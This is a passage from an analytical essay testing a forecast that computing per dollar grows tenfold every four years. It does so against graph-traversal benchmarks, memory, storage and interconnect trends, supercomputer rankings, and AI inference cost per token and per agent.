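| November 2024 | 152,064 | 2⁴³ | 6,788 | 204,068 |

The last two scores come from two announcements by Fujitsu (2024), and the earlier figures come from the Graph 500 lists. The score rose by 47% between November 2023 and November 2024 on the same number of nodes. It has doubled since 2020 on slightly fewer nodes.

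Fixstars, a software company on the team, lists its techniques in *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500*. They include compressing the graph, avoiding redundant searches, tuning the network traffic and removing vertices that can't affect the result. Some of this work happens before timing for the TEPS score starts. Set-up time grew tenfold while the graph grew fourfold, and is now nearly two hours, compared with about 44 seconds for all 64 searches.

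Counting set-up time would reverse the ranking. If the score covered the set-up and all 64 searches, Fugaku would get roughly 1,300 GTEPS, and Frontier, which needed only 30 seconds to set up its smaller graph, would get about 16,600. Including set-up makes the score more useful for someone who searches a graph only a few times, but set-up time hardly matters for a simulation that uses the same connections billions of times.

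Software gains of this size complicate forecasting. Between two runs five months apart, the score per H100 rose by about 60%, which would take ten months at the projected rate of tenfold every four years. A forecaster could not have predicted that rise from the trend in chip prices, and nobody can repeat the improvement once the software is close to what the hardware allows.

### The price in 2025

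If performance per dollar had grown tenfold every four years, the price per GTEPS would have fallen about 450-fold, from $11,000 in spring 2015 to $25 in November 2025. At that price, the cluster that set the record that month would have cost about $10 million, or $1,250 for each of its 8,192 H100s.

NVIDIA gave no price, but Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of the chip alone at $26,000. Assuming that servers, networking and installation add no more than the price of the chip, the total is $26,000 to $52,000 per GPU. On that estimate, the cluster cost $210 million to $430 million, or $520 to $1,040 per GTEPS, which is 21 to 42 times the projected price.

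TEPS per dollar therefore grew 11-fold to 21-fold in about ten and a half years, or tenfold every 8 to 10 years. The result depends on the starting date, because AI Impacts used a price that was already three years old. The table below shows three ways to count.

| Period | Projected price per GTEPS | Years per tenfold, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 to November 2025 | $25 | 8–10 |
| Sequoia's purchase in 2012 to November 2025 | $5 | 10–13 |
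| Installation of each machine, 2012 to 2023 | $20 | 8–11 |

The first row tests the projection as AI Impacts made it. But a new machine in 2015 would probably have cost less per GTEPS than Sequoia did in 2012, so this row overstates how fast later progress was. The second row uses the right date for Sequoia's price, and the projection is then off by a factor of more than a hundred. The third compares hardware of known age, although it pairs chips from 2023 with their lower price in 2025. None of the rows adjusts for inflation, and doing so would make the fall in price somewhat larger. But if Mira really cost $50 million, TEPS were already much cheaper in 2015, and growth since then has been slower than any row shows.

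The projected price can be checked against the cost of electricity alone, without a purchase price. The Graph 500 list gives Fugaku's power draw as 14,961 kilowatts, which costs $748 an hour at the $0.05 per kilowatt-hour that AI Impacts assumed. If the power draw hasn't changed, dividing by Fugaku's best score gives an electricity cost of $0.0037 per GTEPS-hour. That is six times the $0.0006 projected for November 2025, which included hardware.

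### Which assumption failed

The identity from the previous section lets us consider the two assumptions separately. Sequoia cost about $15,300 per Linpack teraflop, and the record H100 cluster cost $710 to $1,430, using the same estimates as above. Linpack FLOPS per dollar therefore grew 11-fold to 21-fold. TEPS per dollar grew by almost the same factor because the two machines have nearly the same ratio of GTEPS to teraflops.

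For this pair, the constant ratio that AI Impacts assumed was about right, and almost all of the error came from assuming that arithmetic per dollar grows tenfold every four years. If the comparison had used a national supercomputer such as Fugaku or Aurora, the ratio would have looked like the bigger problem.

The agreement also depends heavily on when the comparison is made. With the software that Eos used, the same H100s would cost $2,200 to $4,400 per GTEPS, and the ratio would be less than a quarter of Sequoia's. Hardware had shifted towards arithmetic, and better software then made up the difference. The ratio stayed constant because these two large changes cancelled out, so it is a poor basis for projecting another decade.

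The comparison also depends on Linpack's use of 64-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the H100's peak is about 990 teraflops, and the best run delivers only 0.05 GTEPS per teraflop. A forecaster who applied the growth of 16-bit arithmetic per dollar to TEPS would have found that the ratio of TEPS to flops fell sharply.

### The brain forecast

The estimate of 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS for the brain comes from multiplying 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. AI Impacts' May 2015 forecast implied that matching the brain would cost $100 an hour by early 2022 for the bottom of the range and by 2028 for the top.

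The record speed rose from barely above the bottom of the range in 2015 to 23 times the bottom, or nearly two thirds of the top, in 2025. The cost has fallen much less than AI Impacts expected. The table is based on the assumptions that an H100 delivers 50 GTEPS in a cluster of any size and that, for an owner, it draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

| Cost per hour | 18,000 GTEPS | 640,000 GTEPS |
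|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| Projected for November 2025 | $10 | $380 |
| Estimated cost to an owner, 2025 | $240–$450 | $8,400–$16,000 |
| Estimated cost to rent, 2026 | $850–$2,100 | $30,000–$76,000 |

The rental figures range from $2.35 an hour, which SemiAnalysis found for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, to $5.97, which AWS charged in October. By either measure, the low estimate has missed its date of early 2022. If an owner's costs keep falling at the rate they have since 2015, they will reach $100 an hour between about 2029 and 2033 for the low estimate and in the 2040s for the high one. These dates are only a rough guide because they are extrapolated from two machines.

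They may still be too early, because modern TEPS scores overstate a machine's ability to model the brain. A search program can skip an edge that leads to a vertex it has already reached, but a spike has to arrive at every synapse, even if another spike has just reached it. The record run must have skipped or combined many edges. If each H100 had one 400-gigabit network link, as in NVIDIA's standard servers, it could send 50 billion bytes a second, or one byte for each edge counted in its score. Just identifying one of the 2²⁸ vertices stored on a GPU takes three and a half bytes.

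A brain simulator could also reduce traffic by sending each spike once to every GPU, which would then pass it on locally. A neuron has roughly 1,800 to 3,200 outgoing synapses, so on a cluster of 360 GPUs this would cut the number of messages by a factor of five to nine. AI Impacts also expected the brain's connections to be easier to handle than a random graph if more of them are local. It thought a spike was probably equivalent to one traversed edge, within a factor of two, but it hadn't investigated this, and it wrote before search programs became so good at skipping edges.

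Storage is a more immediate obstacle at the low end of the estimate. Reaching 18,000 GTEPS takes only 360 H100s, or 45 nodes. Based on the memory that Graph500 lists for eos-dfw, those nodes would hold about 121 trillion bytes, less than one byte for each of 180 trillion synapses. LineShine, which now runs a simulator built for 100 trillion synapses, has 22,680 nodes, each with 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, according to *CerebroSim* (2026). Its fast memory alone comes to about 14 bytes per synapse. A buyer who wants to run a whole brain may therefore have to pay for a much larger machine than the TEPS estimate implies, just to store the connections.

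## Projecting memory, communication and storage per dollar

Records of memory prices and specifications go back much further than graph-traversal scores, so a forecaster can measure how fast memory has improved instead of assuming it improved as fast as arithmetic. Capacity, bandwidth and latency (the delay before the first data arrive) have improved at different rates. Most of the records describe single chips or whole machines, though, and if a newer chip costs more, the gain per dollar is smaller than the gain per chip.

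### Arithmetic and memory on the same chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 chips that AI developers used between 2010 and 2023. Per chip, the speed of 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Over ten years, the rates for arithmetic and bandwidth give very different gains:

- arithmetic: 2^(10/2.3) ≈ 20-fold
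- memory bandwidth: 2^(10/4.1) ≈ 5-fold

Applying the arithmetic rate to bandwidth would have overestimated its growth almost fourfold. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 90% interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 2.6 years for arithmetic and 3 to 5 years for bandwidth. Among 1,948 other GPUs, Epoch AI found that bandwidth also grew more slowly than arithmetic, doubling every 3.6 years, though the gap was smaller.

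NVIDIA's newest chips have not followed these trends. The next table compares the H100 of 2022 with Rubin, which went on sale in 2026. The memory figures for the H100 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and the Rubin figures from NVIDIA. All of these figures are per chip.

| Per chip | H100 | Rubin | Gain | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 67 | 130 | 1.9-fold | 14 |
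| 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0-fold | 6.6 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, tensor cores | 1,980 | 17,500 | 8.8-fold | 4.2 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 | 3.6-fold | 7.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7-fold | 5.3 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3-fold | 7.6 |

Extrapolating Epoch AI's trends over these four years would have given a 3.3-fold gain in 32-bit arithmetic and a twofold gain in memory bandwidth. The actual gains were almost the reverse. AI developers were moving to shorter number formats, so NVIDIA had more reason to speed up memory than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

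Whether memory is still falling behind arithmetic therefore depends on the number format. In the time it takes to read one number from memory, the H100 can do about 590 operations at either 16 or 8 bits, because an 8-bit number takes half as long to read and the chip works on it twice as fast. Rubin can do about 420 operations per number at 16 bits and about 910 at 8 bits, so its memory is faster relative to its arithmetic than the H100's at 16 bits, but slower at 8 bits.

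Two chips are weak evidence of a trend. Rubin also has two large pieces of silicon in its package and the H100 has one, so some of the gain per chip comes from using more silicon. Memory can also improve without faster arithmetic, as it did in the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity. Bandwidth growth would look much slower if the comparison started from the H200.

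An engineer from the memory maker Micron was more pessimistic at a conference in August 2026, saying that the arithmetic speed of AI chips roughly triples every two years while memory bandwidth less than doubles (황, 2026, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM"*). Tripling every two years is a tenfold gain every 4.2 years, the same as the table's 8-bit rate. But bandwidth grew about 2.4-fold every two years from the H100 to Rubin, so Micron's bandwidth figure is too low for these chips. Micron also benefits if customers see memory as the bottleneck.

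Even so, NVIDIA got less bandwidth than it wanted. Its preliminary datasheet of June 2026 listed Rubin's bandwidth at 22 trillion bytes per second, about 15% more than the current specification. NVIDIA had asked its suppliers for memory that ran well above the industry's standard speed, and they struggled to make it, according to SemiAnalysis. A forecast based on announced specifications would already have been too high before the chip reached most customers.

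### Bandwidth and capacity per dollar

At Epoch AI's prices for the H100 and the GB300, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew tenfold every 8 years. The GB300 has 278 gigabytes of memory, reads 8 trillion bytes per second and exchanges 1.8 trillion with other chips. The same prices therefore give the following rates:

- memory capacity per dollar: tenfold about every 5 years
- memory bandwidth per dollar: tenfold about every 9 years
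- chip-to-chip bandwidth per dollar: tenfold about every 13 years

Only capacity comes near the four-year rate, and the comparison spans little more than two years.

Longer records show slower growth in bandwidth per dollar, but their rates differ widely. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, 32-bit arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Multiplying that by the trend in bandwidth per unit of arithmetic gives a tenfold gain in bandwidth per dollar about every 12 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 5.6% a year for NVIDIA's top chips, which would take 42 years to produce the same gain. Bandwidth per chip grew faster in their sample than in Epoch AI's, but prices rose almost as fast as bandwidth. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation and included cheaper cards, but had prices for only 33 chips. Buyers of the best chip available have gained far less bandwidth per dollar than those who also considered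 cheaper ones.

Chip designers can also change memory capacity without changing bandwidth, and a single growth rate for "memory per dollar" would miss this. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on AI chips consists of stacked memory chips. Taller stacks hold more data, while bandwidth depends on the number of stacks, the width of their connections and the speed of each connection. NVIDIA reduced the planned height of the stacks in Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, from twelve layers to eight, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*. That saves a third of the memory chips without necessarily reducing bandwidth. SemiAnalysis attributes the change to customers who run AI models and now care more about the cost of bandwidth than the cost of capacity.

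Total memory bandwidth has grown much faster than these rates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 4.0 to 4.5), reaching 70 million trillion bytes per second by the end of 2025. But companies achieved most of that growth by buying more chips, so it reflects how much they spent as well as how much bandwidth each dollar bought.

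The rush to buy AI chips has also made memory scarce. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only 12% of its advanced processor silicon output. HBM and the packaging that joins it to the processor limited how many AI chips the industry could make. When memory is scarcer than arithmetic circuits, its price per unit is likely to fall more slowly than theirs.

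### Links between chips and the delay in using them

Bandwidth between chips depends on which link the data take. PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and its accelerator, went from 32 billion bytes per second on AI chips in 2011 to 128 billion in 2023, a rate of tenfold every 20 years. NVIDIA's own link, NVLink, was seven times as fast as PCI Express on the H100. Using the fastest link at each date would therefore combine the slow growth of PCI Express with the jump to NVLink.

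NVLink, the faster link, also connects only the GPUs within a rack. A Rubin GPU exchanges 3 trillion bytes per second with the other GPUs in its rack of 72, but only 0.45 trillion with the wider network. NVLink's growth rate is therefore the wrong one to use for a large graph search or any other job that spans many racks.

Latency, the delay before data arrive, has improved more slowly than bandwidth. Patterson (2004), in *Latency Lags Bandwidth*, compared at least two decades of progress in processors, memory, disks and local networks, and proposed as a rule of thumb that latency improves by a factor of no more than 1.2 to 1.4 in the time that bandwidth doubles. For memory modules, bandwidth rose about 120-fold between 1980 and 2000, while latency fell about fourfold. For disks, bandwidth rose about 143-fold between 1983 and 2003, while latency fell about eightfold.

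The rule implies a power law like the ones used to convert MIPS to FLOPS. If latency improves by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for each doubling of bandwidth, the exponent is between log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 and log₂ 1.4 = 0.49. Even if bandwidth grew tenfold every four years, latency would take 8 to 15 years to improve tenfold. Patterson measured these gains per device and did not adjust them for price.

Latency improves more slowly than bandwidth partly because engineers can add bandwidth by building more connections side by side, which doesn't make signals arrive sooner. Signals take time to cross a chip or a room, and some ways of raising bandwidth, such as queuing requests to keep the link busy, make each request wait longer. Patterson also thought that bandwidth was easier to sell.

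How much this matters depends on how many requests a program can make at once. A graph search can look up many vertices in parallel, so it avoids much of the waiting. A program that follows a single chain of links has to wait for each request to finish, because the result determines the next address. Its speed therefore increases only as fast as latency falls, and latency improves more slowly than any other measure in this section.

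### HPCG against Linpack

The HPCG benchmark tests memory bandwidth on whole supercomputers, and its results go back far enough to show how the ratio of data movement to arithmetic has changed. The table shows the machine with the highest HPCG score on six dates. The scores come from the TOP500 and HPCG lists, the last two from the TOP500 lists for November 2025 and June 2026.

| List | HPCG leader | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of Linpack |
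|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| November 2016 | K computer | 10.5 | 0.60 | 5.7% |
| June 2018 | Summit | 122 | 2.93 | 2.4% |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| November 2025 | El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |

The record HPCG score grew 28-fold between June 2014 and November 2020, or tenfold every 4.5 years, which is close to the four-year rate. The same machines' Linpack scores grew more slowly, tenfold every 5.8 years. Growth in the HPCG record then almost stopped. It rose by 37% in the five and a half years from Fugaku to LineShine, while Linpack performance rose fivefold. LineShine still led both rankings in November 2026 with the same scores, according to Xinhua.

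A forecaster who measured the ratio in 2020 would have concluded that data movement was catching up with arithmetic. None of these scores is per dollar, so the early growth may also reflect larger budgets. Some of the growth also came from software, since the K computer's score rose by about 40% between 2014 and 2016 on the same hardware.

Three of these machines, the K computer, Fugaku and LineShine, use no GPUs, which makes them easier to compare. The K computer could do 2 operations for each byte it read from memory, Fugaku 3.3 and LineShine 15. The LineShine figure is based on the memory bandwidth Cozma gives for its processor, 4 trillion bytes per second. As operations per byte rose, HPCG performance fell from 5.7% of Linpack performance on the K computer to 3.6% on Fugaku and 1.0% on LineShine.

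LineShine has five times Fugaku's Linpack speed, but its HPCG score is only 1.4 times as high because the two machines have similar total memory bandwidth. LineShine's 45,360 processors can read about 181,000 trillion bytes per second, 1.1 times the roughly 163,000 trillion that Fugaku's 158,976 processors can read.

A high ratio of HPCG to Linpack can come from a low Linpack score as well as from fast memory. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine built from NVIDIA's B200 chips, reaches 2.8% of its Linpack score on HPCG, nearly three times LineShine's share. The B200 has fast memory, but NVIDIA gave it little capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps the Linpack score down. For a buyer who only wants fast HPCG results, the relevant measure is HPCG score per dollar, not the ratio.

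The ratio of HPCG to Linpack performance can also differ between machines with the same chip. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), the highest newcomer in November 2026, Hangang in South Korea, scored 4.29 petaflops on HPCG and 342.6 on Linpack. That is a ratio of 1.25%. The Swiss machine Alps uses the same NVIDIA chip and the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise design, but its ratio is only 0.84%. The difference is as large as the change from ten years of drift at 4% a year. It probably comes from tuning, or from how much of each machine the operators used.

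The record is also incomplete. The first HPCG list had 15 entries and the November 2025 list had 129, or about a quarter of the TOP500, according to the benchmark's own site (HPCG, 2025). JUPITER Booster, one of the five exascale machines, has no HPCG score. Only 27 new systems joined the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest ever, because so much new hardware now goes into AI clusters whose owners rarely submit them to the rankings.

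### Storing, moving and transforming information

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2006), Koh and Magee grouped technologies by whether they store information, move it or transform it by calculation. This let them follow each function for about a century as one device replaced another, from punched cards to disks and from telegraph cables to optical fibre. Performance grew by roughly 19% to 37% a year, or tenfold every 7 to 13 years, depending on the function and the measure.

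These rates are slower than the four-year rate mainly because they include the slow decades before electronic computers. They also mix measures per dollar with measures of size and speed, so they can't directly replace a forecast of price-performance.

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee and colleagues (2016) broke the functions down into specific technologies and fitted trends to 28 of them. An exponential curve described each one fairly well, but the rates ranged from about 3% to 65% a year. Processors and magnetic storage improved by more than 30% a year, memory chips by more than 40%, wireless communication by about 50% and optical fibre by about 65%. Only fibre came near the 78% a year needed for a tenfold gain every four years.

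In their data, moving information improved faster than transforming it, the opposite of what Epoch AI found for AI chips. Both results can be right because they cover different kinds of communication. Engineers can send more data down an existing fibre by adding colours of light, but they can't add connections to a memory chip as easily. Forecasters therefore need separate growth rates for fibre and memory bandwidth.

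### Memory and disk prices

Disk storage is the best example of a measure other than arithmetic that grew tenfold per dollar every four years. Komorowski (2009), in *A History of Storage Cost*, collected disk prices from 1980 onwards and found that a dollar bought ten times as much space every 48 months. The price of a gigabyte fell from about $2 million to about 11 cents. A forecaster in 2009 had almost thirty years of evidence that disk space per dollar grew at the same rate as arithmetic per dollar.

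The match between growth in disk storage per dollar and growth in computing per dollar was a coincidence. Disk makers cut prices by packing magnetic bits more tightly onto each platter, which had little to do with the smaller transistors that made arithmetic cheaper. When progress in one technique slowed, the other did not have to slow too.

Soon afterwards, in late 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made a large share of the world's disk drives and their parts, and prices jumped. Production recovered, but progress did not return to its old rate. Manufacturers were finding it harder to make magnetic bits smaller without losing the data. They had hoped to solve this by heating the disk with a laser while writing data, but that method took many years longer than planned.

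Backblaze, a company that stores data for other firms, paid about 11 cents per gigabyte for hard drives in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, according to *The Cost of Hard Drives Over Time* (2022). Storage per dollar therefore grew eightfold in 13 years, or tenfold every 14 to 15 years. At tenfold every four years, it would have grown almost 1,800-fold, and the 2022 price would have been 0.006 cents per gigabyte. Despite that rate's long and regular record, a projection based on it would have overestimated the gain by a factor of more than 200.

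The amount of DRAM, the main memory of computers, that a dollar buys has grown at close to the four-year rate, but never matched it for as long as computing per dollar did. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020) found that the price fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020. From 2010 onwards, the decline slowed to a rate of tenfold in about 14 years. A DRAM cell stores a bit as an electric charge, and manufacturers can't shrink the cell much further without making the charge too small to hold or read reliably.

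Samsung then raised its contract price for a 32-gigabyte server module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, Reuters reported that month. The price per gigabyte rose from $4.66 to $7.47. At the slow rate since 2010, this increase cancels about three years of progress.

AI was the main cause. Memory makers use many of the same factories for ordinary DRAM and HBM, and Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. As the makers switched production to HBM for AI chips, they had less capacity for other memory. New factories take years to build, so they could not increase supply quickly.

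The rise continued into 2026. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* gives an earlier estimate of about $1.2 million for the 54 trillion bytes of ordinary memory in a rack of Rubin chips, or $22 per gigabyte. This is a different kind of module from Samsung's, so the two prices are only roughly comparable. Memory of all kinds would have made up about 29% of the rack's hardware cost, compared with a preferred share of about 20%. NVIDIA reportedly responded by halving the memory attached to the rack's CPUs and leaving the HBM on its GPUs unchanged.

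Expensive memory also raises the price of arithmetic, because processors need memory and buyers must pay for both. If memory accounts for 29% of a rack's cost and its price doubles, the rack costs 29% more and arithmetic per dollar falls by 22%, even though the processors are as fast as before.

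## Projecting AI work done per dollar

Companies that run language models buy arithmetic and memory together to get work done. They may measure that work in tokens, AI agents running at once or completed tasks. The work done per dollar also depends on the software and the model, so it can grow at a different rate from any chip specification.

### From bandwidth to tokens per second

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. To produce one token, a chip reads each weight the model uses from memory and does about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. For a single request, memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling:

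tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

For example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 billion bytes. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can read all the weights 48 times a second and produce at most 48 tokens. Its 8-bit arithmetic is fast enough for about 14,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis lists bandwidths of 4.8 trillion bytes per second for the H200 and 8 trillion for the B200, which raise the maximum to 69 and 114 tokens per second.

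The model processes all the tokens in a prompt at once, so the speed of arithmetic usually limits this step. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, reading the weights from memory once takes about 0.02 seconds, while the 1,120 trillion operations take at least 0.57 seconds, so faster memory would hardly help.

The H200 is a good test of how much memory matters because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output when running Meta's Llama 70B. A forecast based on operations would have predicted no gain. Bandwidth accounts for only a 43% gain, and the rest probably comes from the H200's larger memory, which can hold more requests at once. After loading the 70-billion-byte model, an H100 has 10 billion bytes left and an H200 has 71 billion.

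When an operator handles requests in a batch, one reading of the weights produces a token for every request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. If the rack reads new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones, a batch of *B* requests takes about

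max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

The first term is the time for arithmetic, and the second is the time for moving data. Reading the weights a thousand times takes nearly all of the 869 milliseconds. Each request adds half a millisecond for reading stored results from its earlier tokens. By this formula, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens per second for one request and 667,000 for a batch of 869 requests. With larger batches, arithmetic limits the speed, so total output stops growing and each user waits longer.

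### Agent capacity grew faster than arithmetic

Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. Both totals count all the AI chips sold to date. Li combined Epoch AI's sales data with its Inference Performance Index, a rating for chips that run trained models. The index takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOPS, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

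The two totals cover the same chips, so dividing one by the other cancels out the spending on them. After a year, the average operation supported an estimated 4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8 times as much agent work.

The newest chips improved by more than this average. If both totals started the year at 1, that year's sales added 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of agent capacity. Each unit of arithmetic in the new chips supported 2.25 times as much agent work as a unit in the older ones. This assumes the older chips' ratings did not change during the year.

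Newer chips account for most of the gain. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it is only about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA attributes the increase in agents per megawatt to fast links between all 72 GPUs in a rack, software that spreads the model across them and 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more GPUs leaves each GPU with fewer weights to read, but the GPUs then have to exchange data quickly.

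This is a vendor's best case, for one model at one required speed. However, the benchmark comes from an outside firm, and Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) also describes a significant improvement from Hopper to Blackwell. Part of the gain per 8-bit operation may come from the fact that Blackwell can do the same work with 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. For example, if arithmetic capacity grows 2.6-fold again but next year's chips support only as much agent work per operation as last year's, agent capacity would grow 3.0-fold, because the better chips already make up most of the total. To keep agent capacity growing 4.6-fold, the next chips would need to support 1.8 times as much work per operation as the last ones.

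In May 2026, Epoch AI had given a lower estimate of 3.4-fold growth in capacity a year. It expected arithmetic to become the limit, because total arithmetic was growing at that rate, more slowly than memory bandwidth. But the estimate assumed every chip was in a 72-GPU rack, so it left out the gain from replacing smaller servers with racks.

### Why a total is not a price

The 4.1-fold annual growth in total memory bandwidth includes growth in spending, so it is not a per-dollar rate. Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying each quarter's chip shipments by the chips' bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch used news reports and company statements to estimate when buyers switched to the H200. The total counts chips shipped, some of which may never enter service.

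It also leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose chips work differently. A forum post, *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, points out that Groq's chip has no high-bandwidth memory. It moves 150 trillion bytes per second using memory built into the processor. If such chips became common, total high-bandwidth memory would be a worse guide to how much AI work the world's chips can do.

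Increased spending can account for much of the growth in a total. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year, although the two trends start a year apart.

The 1.8-fold annual gain in work per operation is more useful because a forecaster can multiply it by growth in operations per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, 8-bit operations per dollar grew 33% a year between the H100 and the GB300, or tenfold every 8 years. Agent work per dollar therefore grew about 2.4-fold a year (1.33 × 1.77), or tenfold every 2.7 years. The 49% annual growth for chips in general would be the wrong rate to use here, since it already includes some of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic.

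This estimate is rough because the price trend compares two chips, while the other figure covers all chips over a single year. The growth rate may also not last. If agent capacity grows 3.0-fold next year while arithmetic grows 2.6-fold, the same calculation gives tenfold growth every 5.2 years for agent hardware, which is slower than the old four-year rate.

### Software gains on the same chips

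*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) contrasts the yearly jumps from new hardware with the continuous gains from software. One such gain comes from reading new prompts while writing answers to earlier ones, which keeps the arithmetic circuits and the memory busy at the same time. In Epoch AI's example with 869 requests, the two stages would take about 2.2 seconds separately but 1.3 seconds together, raising output 1.7-fold on the same hardware.

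Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the predictions at once, so it can produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. According to Epoch AI, good versions triple the speed of writing answers at a given batch size, but total output rises only 1.6-fold to 2-fold because reading prompts gets no faster. The technique doesn't help when arithmetic already limits speed.

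Epoch AI also compared its calculations with 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, on NVIDIA chips. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

The same percentages give a rough limit on the gains from better tuning. Full use of the arithmetic circuits would make arithmetic-limited work about 1.5 times as fast, and full use of memory bandwidth would make memory-limited work 3.3 times as fast. The 3.3 is probably too optimistic, since delays from communication between GPUs also lower the 30% figure. Operators can still find new methods that need less arithmetic or data for each token, but tuning software for one model on one chip can't produce tenfold gains indefinitely.

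### The price of a fixed level of performance

Developers can keep lowering costs by training smaller or more efficient models that do the same work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

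Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of that fall. To separate out the effect of competition between sellers, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can download and run. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithms improved about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and puts the hardware gain at about 1.3-fold. Together, hardware and algorithms lowered the price of a fixed score about 4.2-fold a year, and hardware contributed less than a fifth of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

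The hardware share may be too low. The gain of 1.3-fold a year matches Rahman's estimate of growth in chip performance per dollar. If that figure covers only arithmetic, any gains from faster memory and links appear in the results as better algorithms. This would not change the total fall in price, but it would matter for forecasts that assume hardware and algorithms will progress at different rates.

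*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a newer and even higher estimate, based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given level of performance fell about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 2,200 times as much AI work after three years, compared with 5.6 times as much arithmetic at the rate of tenfold every four years.

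In an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, put the fall much higher, at about 60-fold a year for equal quality. He credited hardware with a roughly 30-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell in the best-tuned systems, but said that better models had contributed most of the progress over three years. That best-case hardware gain is compatible with Li's much smaller average, which includes all the older chips still in the total.

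The falling price of reaching a given benchmark score can exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. It also suggests that models below some minimum size may never become good general agents, which would eventually slow the fall in prices.

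The measured fall in AI prices depends heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as official statisticians do for software, prices fell only about 10% a year (0.10 log points). When Zhu adjusted for quality using benchmark scores, they fell 52% a year (0.73 log points). Most of the improvement reached customers through better models rather than lower prices for existing ones.

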